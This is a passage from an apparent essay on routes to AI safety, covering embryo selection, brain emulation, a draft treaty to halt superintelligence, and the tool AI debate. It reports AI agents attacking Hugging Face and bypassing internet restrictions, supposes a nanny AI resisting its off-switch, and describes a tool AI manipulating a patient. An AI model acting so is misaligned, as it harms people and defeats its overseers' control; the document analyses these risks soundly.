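| 5% | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The second row is close to the maximum that Gwern calculated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using 2016 and 2017 data, for scores based on common genetic variants. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis, reports that a 2022 score predicted 4.9% of the variation in IQ. It estimates that even the best possible predictor of this kind would add at most about 6 points when selecting from ten embryos.

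The most optimistic recent figure is a gain of about 7 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos. It comes from the online calculator of Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, as reported in a reader's comment in Aporia Magazine. By the formula, a gain that large requires a score that predicts about 18% of the variation in IQ. That would be a large improvement on 2022, but the figure is a seller's claim and assumes that the chosen embryo implants successfully.

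Real patients often do worse. Gwern put the median number of embryos at around five, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. With the best polygenic score available in 2016, these losses cut the expected gain from about 3 IQ points to less than 1.

Larger gains would need many rounds of selection. In iterated embryo selection, which Shulman described in 2009, scientists would:

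1. Test a set of embryos and choose those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, in six months or less.
3. Cross the new sperm and eggs to make more embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes add up, and only then implant an embryo.

If every round added 11.5 points, five rounds would add about 58 and ten about 115. The real gains would shrink as selection used up the variation among the embryos. Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years, but thought that sperm and eggs made from stem cells could allow very large changes. However, the biology is unsolved, the resulting children would be less closely related to their parents, and scientists would need many donors to avoid inbreeding.

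Cloning wouldn't require anyone to know which genes affect intelligence. Gwern estimated that a clone of an exceptionally able donor could be three or four standard deviations (45 to 60 IQ points) above average. But many countries ban human cloning, hardly anyone has researched it, and Gwern did not expect people to use it on any scale.

### How many people have an IQ of 180?

On a normal curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, an IQ of 180 is 5.33 standard deviations above the average. About one person in 21 million reaches it. A modest shift in the average changes that number a great deal:

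| Average IQ | People at 180 or above | Number among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 21 million | 390 |
| 105 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 110 | 1 in 650,000 | 12,000 |
| 115 | 1 in 140,000 | 59,000 |

Raising everyone's IQ by ten points would multiply the number of people with an IQ of 180 or higher by about 32, which is why small average gains appeal to people who want more geniuses. But IVF can't shift the average of the whole world. If parents used it for a million children a year and gained ten points each time, which is more than current tests can deliver, each year's children would include one or two at that level, compared with one every twenty years or so without embryo selection.

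The absolute numbers are very unreliable. If the standard deviation were 16 instead of 15, there would be about 2,300 people with an IQ of 180 or above, not 390. If the world average were 90 instead of 100, there would be about eight. When commenters on *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) lowered the assumed world average from 100 to 90, their estimate of how many people have an IQ above 145 fell from about 11 million to 1 million.

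The effect of a shift varies somewhat less. Under each of these three assumptions, a ten-point rise multiplies the number of people at 180 by between 20 and 50. This still assumes that IQ follows a normal curve far beyond the range anyone can check. Test makers calibrate their tests on thousands of people, so they can't directly measure what one person in 20 million can do.

### Whole brain emulation

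To emulate a brain, researchers have to map its wiring, record how its neurons behave, and write a computer model that reproduces that behaviour. Mapping destroys the brain, because researchers preserve it and then cut it into very thin slices. They photograph the slices and use software to trace each neuron from one image to the next.

Mapping brains has become much cheaper. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human checking. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough. Scientists can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that the connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes, and can give each neuron its own colour. AI has also cut the human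 checking by a factor of about 80. So far, though, scientists have complete wiring diagrams only for the adult brains of tiny animals such as worms and fruit flies.

Recording is much further behind. The best recording of single neurons across an entire adult animal covers about half of the roughly 300 neurons in a worm, for a few minutes. Without better recordings, scientists have to guess many of the numbers in their models. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, at 1/120 of normal speed. But they inferred the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells. The same year, a group at Berkeley used the real wiring of a fruit fly's brain to reproduce feeding and grooming, with most of the simulated brain inactive.

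None of this would yet produce an emulation that could work as a researcher. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) notes that most demonstrations keep the strength of the connections between neurons fixed, so the emulation can't learn or form new memories. Learning depends on chemical changes over hours and days, and scientists have no way to observe these at single connections in a living brain. Small errors could matter a lot, since drugs, hormones and lack of sleep all affect how people learn and feel. The memo suggests that an upload might be "effectively drunk or insane".

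Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, but says the human date could be 20 to 50 years too early. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives an estimate of "likely a few decades". *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

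The first human emulation would probably be a composite of data from many brains. Such a composite might be useful for medicine, but Dai's strategy needs particular people with rare abilities, preferably people whom others trust.

### The time each route needs

In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in existential risk and AI safety gave forecasts for general AI, and their median date for a 50% chance of it was 2033. People who worry about AI may expect it sooner than others do, but enhancement would come too late even if general AI arrived a decade later than they forecast.

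A commenter on *New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026) points out that an enhanced child born today would not be a working researcher for 20 to 25 years, which means 2046 at the earliest. Today's methods would also add only a few IQ points. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* thought $200 million to $1 billion might solve the technical problems of stronger methods in five to ten years. The children would then need 20 to 25 years to grow up and become researchers, which gives a date between 2051 and 2061. Another commenter guessed about fifty years, because people would want to see a lightly modified generation reach adulthood before trying larger changes.

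TsviBT, a researcher who writes under that name and works on intelligence amplification, replies that nobody knows when general AI will arrive, and that getting enhancement ten years sooner would help even if it is still 40 or 50 years away. A simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose general AI is equally likely to arrive in any year that it hasn't already arrived, and the average wait is W years. The chance that it hasn't arrived by year t is then e^(−t/W). Moving enhancement from year 40 to year 30 raises the chance that enhancement comes first by

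e^(−30/W) − e^(−40/W)

The extra chance of having enhanced people in time is about 10% if W is 40 and about 0.2% if W is 5. It is about 3% if W is 10, which roughly fits the median forecast of 2033. So TsviBT is right that the work can be worthwhile even if AI will probably come first. But the enhanced people would still have to solve the problem.

Advanced AI could help to build whole brain emulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that even with that help, a human emulation would take at least six months, and quite possibly over a year, because neurons have to grow in the laboratory and scientists would want to test the method on mice. Running one would initially take around 20,000 advanced AI chips and cost about $40,000 an hour, for a mind that works at one to five times human speed. If AI developers were racing each other, they would have built much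 better AI by the time an emulation was ready. The paper argues that emulation could matter only if the world first stops AI development and keeps it stopped for long enough.

An older worry is that emulation research would produce dangerous AI before it produced an emulation. Engineers who understood only some of the brain's methods could use them to build AI without copying any particular person. This objection was serious when nobody knew how to build a general AI, but it has less force now that companies have built very capable systems with little help from brain scans. The same memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would make general AI arrive only about a day sooner. An AI model wrote most of the appendix behind that estimate, so it is very rough, but it would have to be too low by a factor of several hundred for the speed-up to reach a year.

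### Would more intelligent people make AI safer?

Making people more intelligent helps only if they contribute more to AI safety than to building dangerous AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, TsviBT (2025) expects that they will, because good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Surgery, for example, takes more knowledge than injuring someone with a knife. Extra intelligence should also be especially useful to people working on safety, because they can't rely on trial and error as much as people building dangerous AI can.

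TsviBT also uses the reversal test, which Bostrom introduced in work on enhancement. If making everybody less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, and the present level is unlikely to be the best, then more intelligence would probably help. But someone who thinks intelligent people speed up AI can reject the first premise, because a less intelligent population would presumably take longer to build it. The present level might also be special because laws and institutions have adapted to it.

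*HIA and X-risk part 2*, by TsviBT, argues against making people more intelligent first, though TsviBT says that only some of its arguments give "real pause" and that others don't reflect TsviBT's own views. Greater intelligence may help AI research more than alignment, because AI research offers many experiments that people can run in parallel, and one successful idea often leads to another. Alignment may depend more on a few people who understand all the known constraints, and on patience, humility and judgement, which IQ tests don't measure well. Regulation may benefit even less, because politicians need time to understand the danger and negotiate, and cleverer researchers won't speed that up much.

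Making people more intelligent wouldn't be enough if it sped up AI and alignment research equally. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. If enhanced people double the speed of both, dangerous AI arrives in 10 years and the solution in 20, which is still too late. In this example, the solution would come first only if enhancement sped up alignment research more than twice as much as AI research.

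TsviBT compares a person whose IQ rises without any gain in wisdom to a three-year-old with an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. A commenter on the post offered some evidence that intelligence and wisdom are separate. Millions of people have an IQ above 145, but almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI, even though the subject is now well known. This suggests that intelligence does little for strategic judgement, though many of those people may disagree about the danger or have no obvious way to help.

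TsviBT replies in part 1 that more intelligent researchers would more easily see where their work was leading. Developers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings as ignorance if many obviously more capable people said that AI was too dangerous to build. This is plausible, but today's developers include very intelligent people who have heard the warnings and carry on. TsviBT also argues that redirecting talent away from AI, or making society wiser, is itself a hard problem that needs more brainpower. That may be true, but more intelligent people won't necessarily work on it, especially if AI companies pay better.

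Which side is right may depend on how much more intelligent people become. According to TsviBT, alignment benefits most from a few extremely intelligent people, while AI research also benefits from many people who are somewhat more intelligent. Today's embryo selection would mostly produce modest gains like these. Producing the extremely intelligent people Dai wanted would probably take iterated selection, cloning, or a method that doesn't exist yet.

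### Power in the hands of an emulation

Enhancement has one clear advantage over building an AI from scratch because it starts with people who already have human values. But those values might not survive a large increase in ability. In a discussion of MIRI's 2024 strategy, one participant argued that even the kindest person, if uploaded, could accidentally destroy everybody else after millions of subjective years as a superintelligence. An experiment might go wrong, or the upload might sincerely conclude that merging everyone into a single mind would be best. Humans may be fairly safe to one another now only because no single person has that much power.

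Early emulations would be too slow for this scenario. At five times human speed, a million subjective years would take 200,000 years. Faster hardware or deliberate enhancement would make the danger arrive much sooner. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* doubts that anyone could enhance an emulation safely. If a common medicine can change someone's personality, making that person vastly more intelligent could change much more. Researchers might also find the effects harder to interpret than changes to an AI whose structure they had designed.

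Another participant in the MIRI discussion replied that uploads would still be safer than AI made by machine learning, because they would think and act much more like people. A more capable mind might also be better at avoiding mistakes. This participant suggested uploading many people and enhancing them slowly, so that none gets far ahead of the others. The first participant agreed that uploads would probably be safer than AI, but expected them to provide only a few extra years, and doubted that ordinary humans could keep control of minds so much more intelligent than their own.

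## Slowing or halting AI development

Enhanced people would need decades to grow up and learn the field, but AI developers may need only years to build superintelligence. Most people who want enhanced humans to work on the problem therefore also want to delay AI. Some people who don't believe in enhancement also favor a delay, because it would give ordinary alignment researchers more time.

The simplest proposal is to slow AI development as a whole. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a grim 2025 forecast, now wants to slow AI research enough to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group doesn't think anyone can prevent superintelligence for good, but it thinks the world could use the delay to prepare.

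Slowing all technologies may not help if protective ones slow down too. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies. The order in which they arrive matters. Suppose a dangerous technology is 10 years away and the protection against it is 15 years away, leaving five years without protection. If both take 50% longer, the gap grows to seven and a half years. Delaying only the dangerous technology by three years and bringing the protection forward by two closes the gap.

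Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2023 for speeding up defensive technology through heavy investment. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about this approach because some weapons, such as engineered diseases, look much easier to make than to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, AIs may for a time be able to attack computer systems that nobody has yet secured.

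Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop frontier AI development on demand. For example, governments would need to know where the AI chips are and have the legal power to stop large training runs. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that somebody should be able to stop its development. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and MIRI welcomed the statement.

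An off switch is only useful if it is used in time, and nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous. With a ban by treaty, governments don't have to wait for that moment. A note to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises governments against measures that only preserve the option of stopping later. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. In a 2026 memo, MIRI adds that AI agents may soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control, so governments shouldn't count on being able to shut down one that has gone wrong.

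### An AI that enforces the delay

In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build a general AI himself, considered using an AI to delay superintelligence. This AI would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a great many robots. It would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work, help to end disease and scarcity, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Its makers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, quickly making itself more intelligent, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

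An AI that hardly rewrites itself doesn't need to prove that a long line of successors will share its goals, so Löb's theorem is much less of an obstacle.

The builders would still face the rest of the friendliness problem. "What a majority would oppose if they knew" is a smaller version of coherent extrapolated volition, and the builders would have to define who counts and what it means for them to know. The AI also has to decide which technologies are a threat, and it might count a device for switching it off as one. Before it hands over control, somebody has to make sure that its successor is friendly. If the builders get any of this slightly wrong, they will have built an almost friendly AI that already controls the robots.

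The nanny is also more intelligent than people, so building it requires much of the same technology the delay was supposed to postpone. The plan makes sense only if a nanny is far easier to make safe than a full friendly AI, and if careful developers finish one before anyone less careful builds a different advanced AI. Pivotal acts depend on the same conditions.

### Four ways governments might respond

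Barnett and Scher leave enforcement to governments. They describe four courses that the politics of AI could take, and rate how much of each major risk every course involves:

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
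| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In the national project, the US government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development everywhere. Under light regulation, private companies keep competing with little interference, roughly as they do now. Barnett and Scher don't expect that to last, because they think governments will step in once AI matters enough to their armed forces and economies.

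Slowing AI through the threat of sabotage resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a strategy that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. As the Center for AI Safety describes it, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance faces preventive sabotage by its rivals. Fear of sabotage could keep progress slow without a treaty. But AI projects would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists yet weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage the projects. Security seems unlikely to stay in that range, particularly if AI stops needing thousands of chips in one place.

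Two people who favour a halt chose the ratings by judgement, without any calculation. But they acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to carry out, would slow down the benefits of AI, and is "not a complete strategy".

### What the draft treaty would forbid

In November 2025 both of them, with two colleagues, published a draft of the treaty that a halt would need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary and draws heavily on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains the articles to general readers, and Scher and colleagues republished the draft in conference proceedings in July 2026.

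The United States and China would sign first, because they lead the field, and other countries would join them. The two would form an Executive Council that makes decisions by consensus. Under it, a technical body would coordinate the inspections and adjust the limits as AI changes.

The draft limits how much computation can be used for training, because nobody can tell in advance what a new AI will be able to do. It measures computation in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications.

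| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Over 10^24 | Banned |
| Over 10^23, on a model from before the treaty | Banned |

The ban would start slightly below the best models of 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. People could keep using these models but couldn't train them much further.

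A limit on computation alone would soon fail, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AIs with less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the amount needed has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10^24 operations to train now would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and its makers would no longer have to report it. A single discovery can also save a lot of computation at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the amount needed by a factor of about seven, roughly two years of ordinary progress.

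The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many sites, and improvements in AI chips. Research on medicine or industrial automation stays legal, provided it doesn't make AI more capable in general.

A narrow ban can push people towards whatever it leaves out. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force but didn't mention rockets, which Germany went on to develop. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by letting the technical body restrict approaches to AI other than today's. They admit that an approach needing far less computing power would be much harder to police.

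### Finding the chips and the people

The inspectors would concentrate on chips because they are expensive and come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs to produce them. Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to a site it has declared. Private owners could still own their chips and use them remotely.

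The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Eight hidden groups of 16, together costing about $4 million, could reach 10^24 in three months if they could train one AI over ordinary internet connections. This is a good reason for the draft to restrict research on training across many sites.

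At the declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure how much power the chips draw, and repeat some of the owner's reported work to check the results. They could also require connections between the chips that are fast enough for running a finished AI but too slow for training a new one. If inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing, the owner has to turn them off.

Hidden chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect it to be quite difficult below 100. The draft's limit is therefore well below the size they are confident anyone can find.

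Research leaves even less evidence for inspectors to find. The draft relies on the fact that few people can do it. The top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, and perhaps only a few hundred of them are critical. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in risky organisations. Member countries would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. These measures might well expose a large secret project, but they would be much less useful against three people with a new idea and ordinary computers.

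### Violators and countries that leave

A country that suspects another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. It could then ask for a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

As a last resort, any treaty member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was over, and it could not annex territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. These provisions would also apply to countries outside the treaty.

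The procedure is weakest when the suspected violator is the United States or China, which is when it matters most. The Council acts only by consensus, and those two countries are at first its only members, so either could block an inspection on its own soil or a finding against itself. The other would have to rely on the inspectors already at the declared sites, its own spies, and finally the threat of force against a nuclear power.

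Abecassis, one of the drafters, compares the agreement to military coalitions that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison seems to describe well how the two powers would treat everyone else, but it is less informative about what they would do if they suspected each other.

A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its larger groups of AI chips and its equipment for making more. It would still face military action if it tried to build a superintelligence afterwards. Scher and colleagues concede that such rules are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

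### How the halt would end

The treaty has no end date, and the halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years and experts agree that the methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project that the whole world can monitor. Governments might add other conditions, such as ones on unemployment or the concentration of power.

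None of these conditions appears in the fifteen articles. Critics have complained that the draft has no exit plan, and they worry that a thirty-year halt could end in a sudden rush. A defender replied that the treaty creates a body that can change the rules when developers produce convincing evidence of safety, and that could choose a slow return. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about a rush, but changes need consensus, so the United States or China could prolong the halt after the other thinks it should end, which gives the other a reason to leave.

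### Would the careful fall behind?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason for a worldwide treaty, though others see it as a reason not to slow down at all.

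Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thought people had given up on slowing AI development too quickly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she pointed out that people have held back other valuable technologies, including human cloning and geoengineering. She also questioned whether AI is an arms race, since racing makes sense only if winning is good for the winner.

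As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, a world in which nobody builds the AI is worth 0, and a catastrophe that kills everyone is worth −D. Suppose also that a country that races while its rival holds back has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe and otherwise wins. Racing is then worth 0.9 − 0.1D, which is better than the 0 it would get by holding back only if D is below 9.

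Suppose the rival is already racing, and that joining in doubles the danger to 20% and gives each side an even chance of winning. Joining is then worth −0.2D and staying out is worth −0.9 − 0.1D, so joining is again better only if D is below 9. A government that thinks human extinction is more than nine times as bad as victory is good should not race, whatever its rival does.

The result changes if a second racer adds no danger. Joining is then worth −0.1D, which is always better than staying out. Each country would still prefer that neither races if D is above 9, but it can safely hold back only if it is sure that the other is doing the same. In that case, inspections matter more than persuasion. The result also depends on how likely a government thinks the catastrophe is. If it puts the chance at 0.1% instead of 10%, it does better by racing while its rival holds back, unless D is above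 999.

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people use the word "race" too freely. Hardly anyone can say which country won the race to electricity or the car, and an early lead in either didn't let any country rule the world. He thought AI would be a race only if it took off so fast that a small lead decided everything, and that people who expect this should be especially worried about alignment. This is a good argument against racing to be a few months ahead in an ordinary industry, but it leaves out intermediate cases. For example, a country two years ahead in tools for cyberattack could do a lot of damage without an intelligence explosion.

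Grace's examples are also less encouraging where governments badly want the technology. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspections, and went on to run a huge secret programme. An essay in Persuasion proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and work towards an international agreement on the principle of "trust but verify". The biological weapons convention relied on trust, with very little verification.

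### Who controls the enforcers?

Stopping everyone from building a superintelligence requires someone to monitor the world's AI chips, keep track of researchers and be ready to attack data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because, if anyone manages to control the first superintelligence, it may be one to ten people with little public oversight. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict publication of nuclear research.

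The draft limits some of the intrusion by leaving existing AIs and small computers alone and allowing no more than 20 challenge inspections per country each year. But the two members of the Council could together amend the treaty without the consent of the other member countries. A country that refused to join could not buy AI chips from the members. India or Brazil would have to accept rules it had no vote on or do without much of the technology, possibly for decades.

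The reply about one to ten people is therefore most persuasive to Americans and Chinese, and even they might doubt that governments would give up such powers once the danger had passed. Barnett and Scher's medium rating for a lasting bad regime seems about right if one shares their view of the alternatives.

### What the time is for

A halt doesn't align any AI, so it only delays the danger if nobody uses the time. Scher and colleagues want people to spend it on alignment research and on preparing for unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. Another use is enhancing human intelligence. Scher and colleagues think even five years could reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough.

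Some AI companies hope a much shorter pause will be enough if AI does the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this because early general AIs may not be able to solve the problem, and more capable ones are more dangerous to use. In both cases, people have to get useful work out of an AI before they know how to make it trustworthy.

A halt would also make some research harder. Karnofsky wanted to wait for more advanced AI to experiment on, but nobody could freely train such AI under the treaty. The technical body could make exceptions for safety work. MIRI wants these exceptions to stay limited, while some other supporters of a slowdown would make them central to the plan. Decades could pass under MIRI's version with little progress on alignment if that progress depends on studying more capable systems, but generous exceptions could defeat the purpose of the treaty if those systems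 are themselves the danger.

AI may also be much less dangerous than any of these people think. If so, thirty years without better general AI would mean losing a great deal of medical progress and economic growth. The draft would preserve some of these benefits by allowing AI for narrow purposes, such as finding new drugs.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

Scher and colleagues conceded in their 2025 draft that governments did not yet have the will to adopt it. As MIRI reported, US Senator Bernie Sanders told an online forum in April 2026 that in the Senate "there has been no serious discussion about this existential threat".

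Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but no one else could enforce the promise or stop the company from dropping it. The news site Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped the promise and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

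In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Most signatories wanted something milder than a halt. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a comparison of pausing to stepping on the brakes, and of pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless someone can turn it off. The letter set no limits and could not be enforced, but it showed that the wish for some control over the speed of AI development had spread to people who build the systems.

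Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic endorsed the letter and cited its own research on AI that improves AI. That research poses a problem for the draft treaty. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing AIs could do little to help create a superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. They warned that once AIs can do a substantial part of AI research, governments will also have to police how people use them, which is more intrusive and much harder to verify.

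Only the companies' own pauses clearly stopped any development in 2026. In July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

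In September 2026, an agent in training bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that the company was pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards.

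These pauses are good evidence against the claim that a leading company can never risk stopping. But nobody outside the companies could have ordered the pauses or extended them. The companies also stopped because something had already gone wrong. Supporters of a halt want people to stop before anything goes wrong, because they fear the first serious accident with a superintelligence will leave nobody alive to learn from it.

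The same month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over what he saw as an irresponsible race. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) adds that the company's alignment lead admitted it had no clear solution for aligning such powerful AI. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Evaluators can warn of dangers, but any limit on the pace would have to come from coordination between companies, which neither company could bring about alone.

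On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure rather than legal penalties. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

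The United States and China have moved slightly closer to what MIRI proposes. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November. Neither limits development, but they resemble the early stages of the path sketched by Scher and colleagues, in which the two countries set up secure channels and exchange information before negotiating limits. MIRI collected Chinese statements since 2017, in a memo updated on 13 October, as evidence that China is willing to engage on international AI governance. The draft treaty would require much more than willingness to engage, because each country's inspectors would have to work inside the other's data centres.

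## Influencing what other developers build

Governments and companies did little in 2026 to limit how capable AI becomes, so anyone who wants a good outcome also has to consider what happens if development continues. One option is to make other developers' systems safer without waiting for a proof, by persuading them to build a less dangerous kind of AI, giving them better ways to test and train it, or using AI to do alignment research.

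### AI that only gives advice

*Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints Karnofsky's 2012 argument for tool AI as an alternative to the Institute's plan. A tool AI works out answers and shows them to a person but doesn't act on them. His example was Google Maps, which scores many routes for distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Nothing in the program rewards getting the driver to take a particular road, so nothing would lead it to trick the driver.

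In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and some good alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can always write a version that only displays the results. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software allowed this, and that a powerful tool AI could help so much with designing a friendly agent that earlier work on friendliness would be unnecessary.

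He had replies to the obvious objections. A tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop, leaving people with a better tool. If it needed more data, it could report this and let people decide whether to collect it.

Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone greedy enough to ignore ordinary caution would ignore friendliness theory too, since applying it would slow the project down just as much. He thought such people were a reason for better security, not more theory. This is a fair point about reckless developers, but it doesn't cover developers who mistakenly think they are being careful.

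### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, written with contributions from Muehlhauser and Shulman, Yudkowsky argued that "show people a plan" is simple to say in English but very hard to turn into mathematics.

Karnofsky had sketched a program that scores every possible action. No real planner can do that, and even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Computer scientists took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a method that solves any position in 20 or fewer. An AI that can outdo people at such problems has to do original research and write its own code, so it is far more powerful than a route finder.

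Displaying the plan is difficult too. When Deep Blue recommends a chess move, its reason is a tree of billions of positions that nobody can read. Programmers would probably respond by telling the AI to prefer plans that people understand and predictions that come true. The AI would then choose its explanations by their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the AI's prediction accurate.

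Yudkowsky concluded that a team building a tool AI would need mostly the same specialists as a team building a friendly agent. He accepted that leaving out self-modification would remove one part of the work.

He also doubted that software naturally works by giving advice. Computers move data around in memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval, because getting human advice on these decisions is more trouble than it is worth. Commenters on Karnofsky's objection added that anyone with a tool AI could easily turn it into an agent, and that people already wanted agents.

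### What happened once AI could act

Developers have since connected AI models that answer questions to computers on which the models can act. Karnofsky was therefore right that people can separate working out an action from carrying it out, but Yudkowsky was right that developers would choose to build systems that do both.

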